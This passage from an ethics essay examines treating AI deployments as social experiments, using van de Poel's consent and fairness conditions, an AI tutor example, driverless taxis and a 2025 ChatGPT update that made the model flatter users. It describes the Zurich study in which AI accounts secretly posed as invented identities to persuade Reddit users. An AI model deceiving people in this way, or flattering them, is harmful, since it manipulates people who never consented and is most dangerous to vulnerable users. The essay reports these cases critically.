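In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something like this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

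Admitting evaluators is easier than agreeing on a pace, because a company can do it alone. Evaluators could also make it harder for a rival to hide what it has learned. Agreeing on a pace requires companies to slow down together, but a holdout need not ruin the agreement. If a rival outside it would reach only a tenth of schools, the supplier's full release would still add 0.45 to the first-period loss, nearly as much as with no rival at all. A company can use holdouts to excuse its own release only when they are large enough to replace most of what the others hold back.

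If competitors agree on a pace, the companies in front may favour one that protects their lead, and competition law may stop rivals from deciding together when to release their products. A government cap on the pace would avoid the legal problem and also bind companies that had refused to join the agreement, at least within that government's borders.

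## Consent and fairness towards those exposed to the risk

A government could set the best possible pace for the AI tutor and still treat the first pupils unfairly. Putting the tutor in every school was worth 0.13 in total, but the losses and gains go to different people. Pupils in the first period have an expected loss of 0.5. The expected gain of 0.63 comes in the second period. If a period lasts five years, most of the first pupils will have left school by then, so the gain will go mainly to younger children.

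A smaller pilot exposes fewer pupils, but each of them still faces the same expected loss. Running the pilot in a tenth of schools reduces the total expected loss to 0.05 only because a tenth as many pupils bear it.

Someone who judges policies only by their total benefits and harms will see nothing wrong with exposing some people to risk for information that benefits others. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research on people, instead puts participants' rights and interests ahead of gaining knowledge. Whether AI companies and ministries should follow the same rule depends on how much a deployment resembles an experiment.

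### New technologies as social experiments

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its social benefits and risks. Google's camera-equipped glasses were experimental in this sense, but a bridge of a familiar design isn't. He thinks that introducing an experimental technology is a social experiment, whether or not anybody calls it one, because it will probably have effects that nobody foresaw.

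The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had made a similar argument in 1983 and proposed informed consent as the main safeguard. Van de Poel thinks consent works badly here. A drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, but an explosion at a chemical plant endangers the whole town. The plant's owner may not be able to identify everyone at risk, and if everyone had to agree, one refusal could block a large benefit to all the others. With a new technology, the information people need to consent may not exist.

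He therefore went back to the principles behind the rules on consent. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on people under four principles from medical ethics, then rewrote them for technology. The result was sixteen conditions:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring that respects privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate, gradual scaling<br>6. Flexibility, without locking society in<br>7. No damage to society's resilience |
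| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve<br>12. Subjects can influence the experiment<br>13. Subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Harm is reversed or, if that is impossible, compensated |

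A planner who wanted only to maximize total net benefit would accept most of the conditions on avoiding harm, since they reduce the harm done in the course of learning. She would have no such reason to accept the conditions on autonomy and justice, because the total is the same whoever bears the loss.

Van de Poel's eighth condition requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit, because he thinks people rarely know enough about a new technology to weigh its benefits against its risks. Almost any company could meet this condition, so a deployer would still need a calculation like Gans's, however rough, to rule out releases that are likely to do more harm than good.

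Van de Poel also treats the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. This flexibility is sensible for rules meant to cover technologies as different as nanotechnology and nuclear power, but it lets a company argue that its release is an exception.

A company that justifies a release by what it will learn is treating the release as an experiment, so it has little basis for objecting to questions about the people exposed to the risk. Some philosophers, cited in *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), reject the comparison with experiments as irrelevant, or as so broad that it explains nothing. Their objection is reasonable when a company sells a product purely for its benefits.

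### A version for AI in schools

Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, adapt the framework to AI in education, with van de Poel as a co-author. They keep the sixteen conditions but turn them into four procedures, which become stricter as teachers hand over more control to the software. They measure this on a six-level scale borrowed from the car industry:

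- **Gradual testing.** Researchers start with prototypes, move to a field experiment and then repeat it with a representative sample. This is compulsory from level 4, where the teacher stops overseeing some of the work.
- **Looking for side effects.** Pupils and teachers need an easy way to report problems. From level 4, researchers must also ask them about problems, with additional consent.
- **Explanation.** Before the trial, researchers register how they expect the software to work, who is responsible and what would make them stop.
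- **Democratic oversight.** At level 2, an ethics committee and a council of students and staff are enough. From level 3, either body can refer a trial to a national public committee, and at level 6 referral is compulsory.

Dekker and colleagues wrote a conceptual article and left testing the procedures on real cases to later studies, so nobody knows whether the procedures would protect pupils better than existing reviews do. The national committee would also have to be created first.

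The authors concede that the six levels are crude but defend them as a way of tracking who is responsible. The levels are a poor guide to how much harm the software could do. A program that advises teachers on which pupils to hold back a year could do far more damage than a fully automatic spelling game.

### People who accepted the terms and people who didn't

The framework gives very different results for a public chatbot and for driverless taxis. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, with driverless taxis under California's current rules.

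| Condition | The ChatGPT update | Driverless taxis in California |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways of learning first | Not met: published tests could have measured flattery | Mostly met: controlled tests, then miles with a safety driver |
| Monitoring | Partly met: users noticed within days | Mostly met for crashes, if companies report honestly |
| Containment and stopping | OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days | The state can limit where cars drive and suspend permits |
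| Gradual scaling | A small trial, then a service with 500 million weekly users | Separate permits for each stage |
| Democratic approval | None | State agencies |
| Consent and withdrawal | Users accepted general terms and could leave | Passengers choose to ride; pedestrians don't |
| Distribution of risk | Flattery is most dangerous to users who are already unwell or deluded | Pedestrians share the risk without getting the ride |

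The taxis do better on almost everything except the consent of bystanders. Once a test begins, a person can no longer walk down the street without being part of the experiment. Mollen and Michael Klenk, in a chapter they wrote together, call this tie between the two "coupling". A sign would tell her about the test, but she could refuse only by staying off the street.

Mollen recounts that Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona with little oversight and without informing the public. The tests continued until one of the cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

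A chatbot's users have more choice, though less than the terms of service imply. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) asks how anyone can meaningfully opt out of an AI system being tried at their workplace or in a government office. A pupil whose school adopts the tutor is in the same position. Chatbots can also harm people who don't use them. People used Grok to make women in photographs appear undressed, whether or not those women had an account.

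People can consent to an unknown risk, as volunteers do when they take the first human dose of a drug. They can do so because the researchers tell them that nobody has taken it before, what would end the trial and what will happen if they fall ill. An AI company could be just as frank, for example by telling parents that it has never followed a child who used the product for more than a month. General terms that mention "possible errors" don't give people this kind of information. But someone who can't refuse hasn't consented, however well the company explains the risk.

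### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them, to test how well AI could persuade people. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments the accounts posted. The Zurich researchers had used AI to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, and tailored some replies accordingly. In 43% of the comments, the AI wrote as someone with a particular identity or experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among these invented identities.

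The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after they had finished it. Their defence, quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, was that "the benefits outweigh the risks". This argument from expected value might be right, since societies need to know how persuasive hidden AI accounts can be.

The moderators replied that the researchers could have learned this without using people who hadn't agreed. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Their objection matches van de Poel's first condition. A downloaded copy can't show how people respond in a live argument, so the secret study could have taught the researchers more.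 But they could have learned much of this from volunteers who knew they might be arguing with machines.

Researchers don't always need consent. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) explains that American research rules allow exceptions when the risk is extremely low and consent is hard to obtain. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) accepts that the public interest can sometimes justify proceeding without consent. The Reddit study had a public-interest purpose, and consent was hard to obtain, but the risk of posing as a trauma counsellor to strangers is not extremely low.

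Ho (2025) reports that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Afterwards, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

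Companies run similar experiments under much looser rules. In 2012 Facebook changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts some users saw, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. The dating site OkCupid told badly matched people that they were good matches, and told them the truth only later. Mollen notes that Cornell University researchers worked on the Facebook experiment, but the university's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had already collected the data by itself. Such gaps let a company carry out the part of a university's experiment that would otherwise need ethics review.

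Researchers arguably need stricter rules than companies because they may be tempted to sacrifice a subject's interests for a discovery, whereas a company normally wants its customers to like the product. But that reason also applies to a company that releases a system to learn from it. The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap between the rules for researchers and those for companies. As Mollen describes it, the Act requires informed consent and extra protection for vulnerable people when companies test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. These rules cover tests before a system goes on sale. After that, the company has other duties but no longer needs each person's consent.

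### What strict consent would cost

Ordinary products also expose people to unknown risks. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) gives the example of the iPhone, which Apple launched in 2007 when nobody knew how near-universal smartphones would affect society. The post praises van de Poel's framework but expresses doubt that people will ever apply it to the latest social networking app.

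If the probability of harm is below 20%, each pupil can expect to gain from the AI tutor, so no pupil is taking a bad bet for the sake of others. Above 20%, the ministry has to rely on what it would learn to justify the deployment, and the deployment becomes unfair to pupils. This threshold no longer separates fair deployments from unfair ones when the benefits and risks go to different people, as they do with the passengers of a self-driving car and the pedestrians around it.

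People can also be too suspicious of experiments. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported that people often objected to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. A ministry that puts an untested AI tutor in every school exposes more pupils to risk, and learns less, than one that puts it in a randomly chosen half of schools. Requiring consent only for the randomised trial would give the ministry a reason to avoid testing whether the tutor works.

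Requiring unanimous consent would block nearly every deployment. If each of 500 residents had a 99% chance of agreeing to a test, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is less than 1%. A veto also harms people, although nobody can name them. For example, Waymo itself estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injuries.

Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but they never agreed to share it with human drivers either. If driverless cars replace more dangerous drivers, they make pedestrians safer, so pedestrians have little reason to object that nobody asked their permission. But this defence requires evidence that the cars are safer, which Uber didn't have in 2018.

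Delay is hardest to defend when the people at risk are also the ones who would benefit. Patients with HIV campaigned for early access to unproven drugs because they expected to die before the drugs were approved. But they were asking to take the risk themselves, so their case supports offering an uncertain technology to informed volunteers much more than it supports imposing one on people who get nothing from it.

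### Approval, compensation and the right to leave

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body, but it isn't always clear whose approval should count when state and local governments disagree. In August 2023 a California state commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of the city's own officials, who complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian during a crash.

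A majority can also approve an experiment because somebody else will bear the risk. If the tutor pilot covers a tenth of schools, families at the other schools can vote for it at no risk to their children during the pilot. Van de Poel acknowledges this danger, so he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice.

Drawing lots makes the vote fairer. With the closely monitored pilot, each school faces a one-in-ten chance of an expected loss of 0.5, and expects to gain about 0.41 in the second period. Before the draw, every school expects to come out about 0.36 ahead, so it could agree in its own interest. Pupils in their final year could not agree on that basis, because they would leave before the gain arrived. The ministry should leave them out of the pilot or offer them some other benefit.

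**Compensation.** The expected later gain is more than enough to compensate pupils for the harm. If the tutor proves harmful, pupils in the pilot suffer a combined net loss of 0.4. The chance of that is 30%, so full compensation would cost 0.12 on average, compared with an expected later gain of 0.41. But the ministry would owe the money only if the tutor proved harmful, and then there would be much less gain to pay it from. It would have to insure the pupils or set the money aside beforehand. The United States does something similar for vaccines. Since 1988, a small tax on each dose has funded compensation for people with recognised injuries, who don't have to prove that anybody was at fault.

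The ministry would also have to know whom to pay because, as Mollen points out, researchers can't compensate people they can't identify. The victim of a car crash is easy to find, and Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car had dragged. But if the tutor lowers marks by a tenth of a standard deviation, the harm shows only in the average, and no pupil can prove that she would have done better without the tutor. Extra teaching for everyone in the pilot would be fairer than asking each family to make a claim. No payment can compensate someone who has died, and a person who would have refused the risk at any price can still object that nobody asked for her consent.

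A right to withdraw protects pupils only if they can be taught without the AI tutor, so the ministry would need to keep enough teachers for those who opt out. Leaving also won't undo any harm the tutor has already done. If struggling pupils leave first, the remaining pupils' marks will make the tutor look better than it is. The ministry can correct for this by still counting the leavers' exam results with those of their original schools.

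Pedestrians can't withdraw from a road test individually, but they could do so as a neighbourhood. California already limits where driverless cars may operate, and it could exclude streets whose residents object, though this would make the taxi service less useful.
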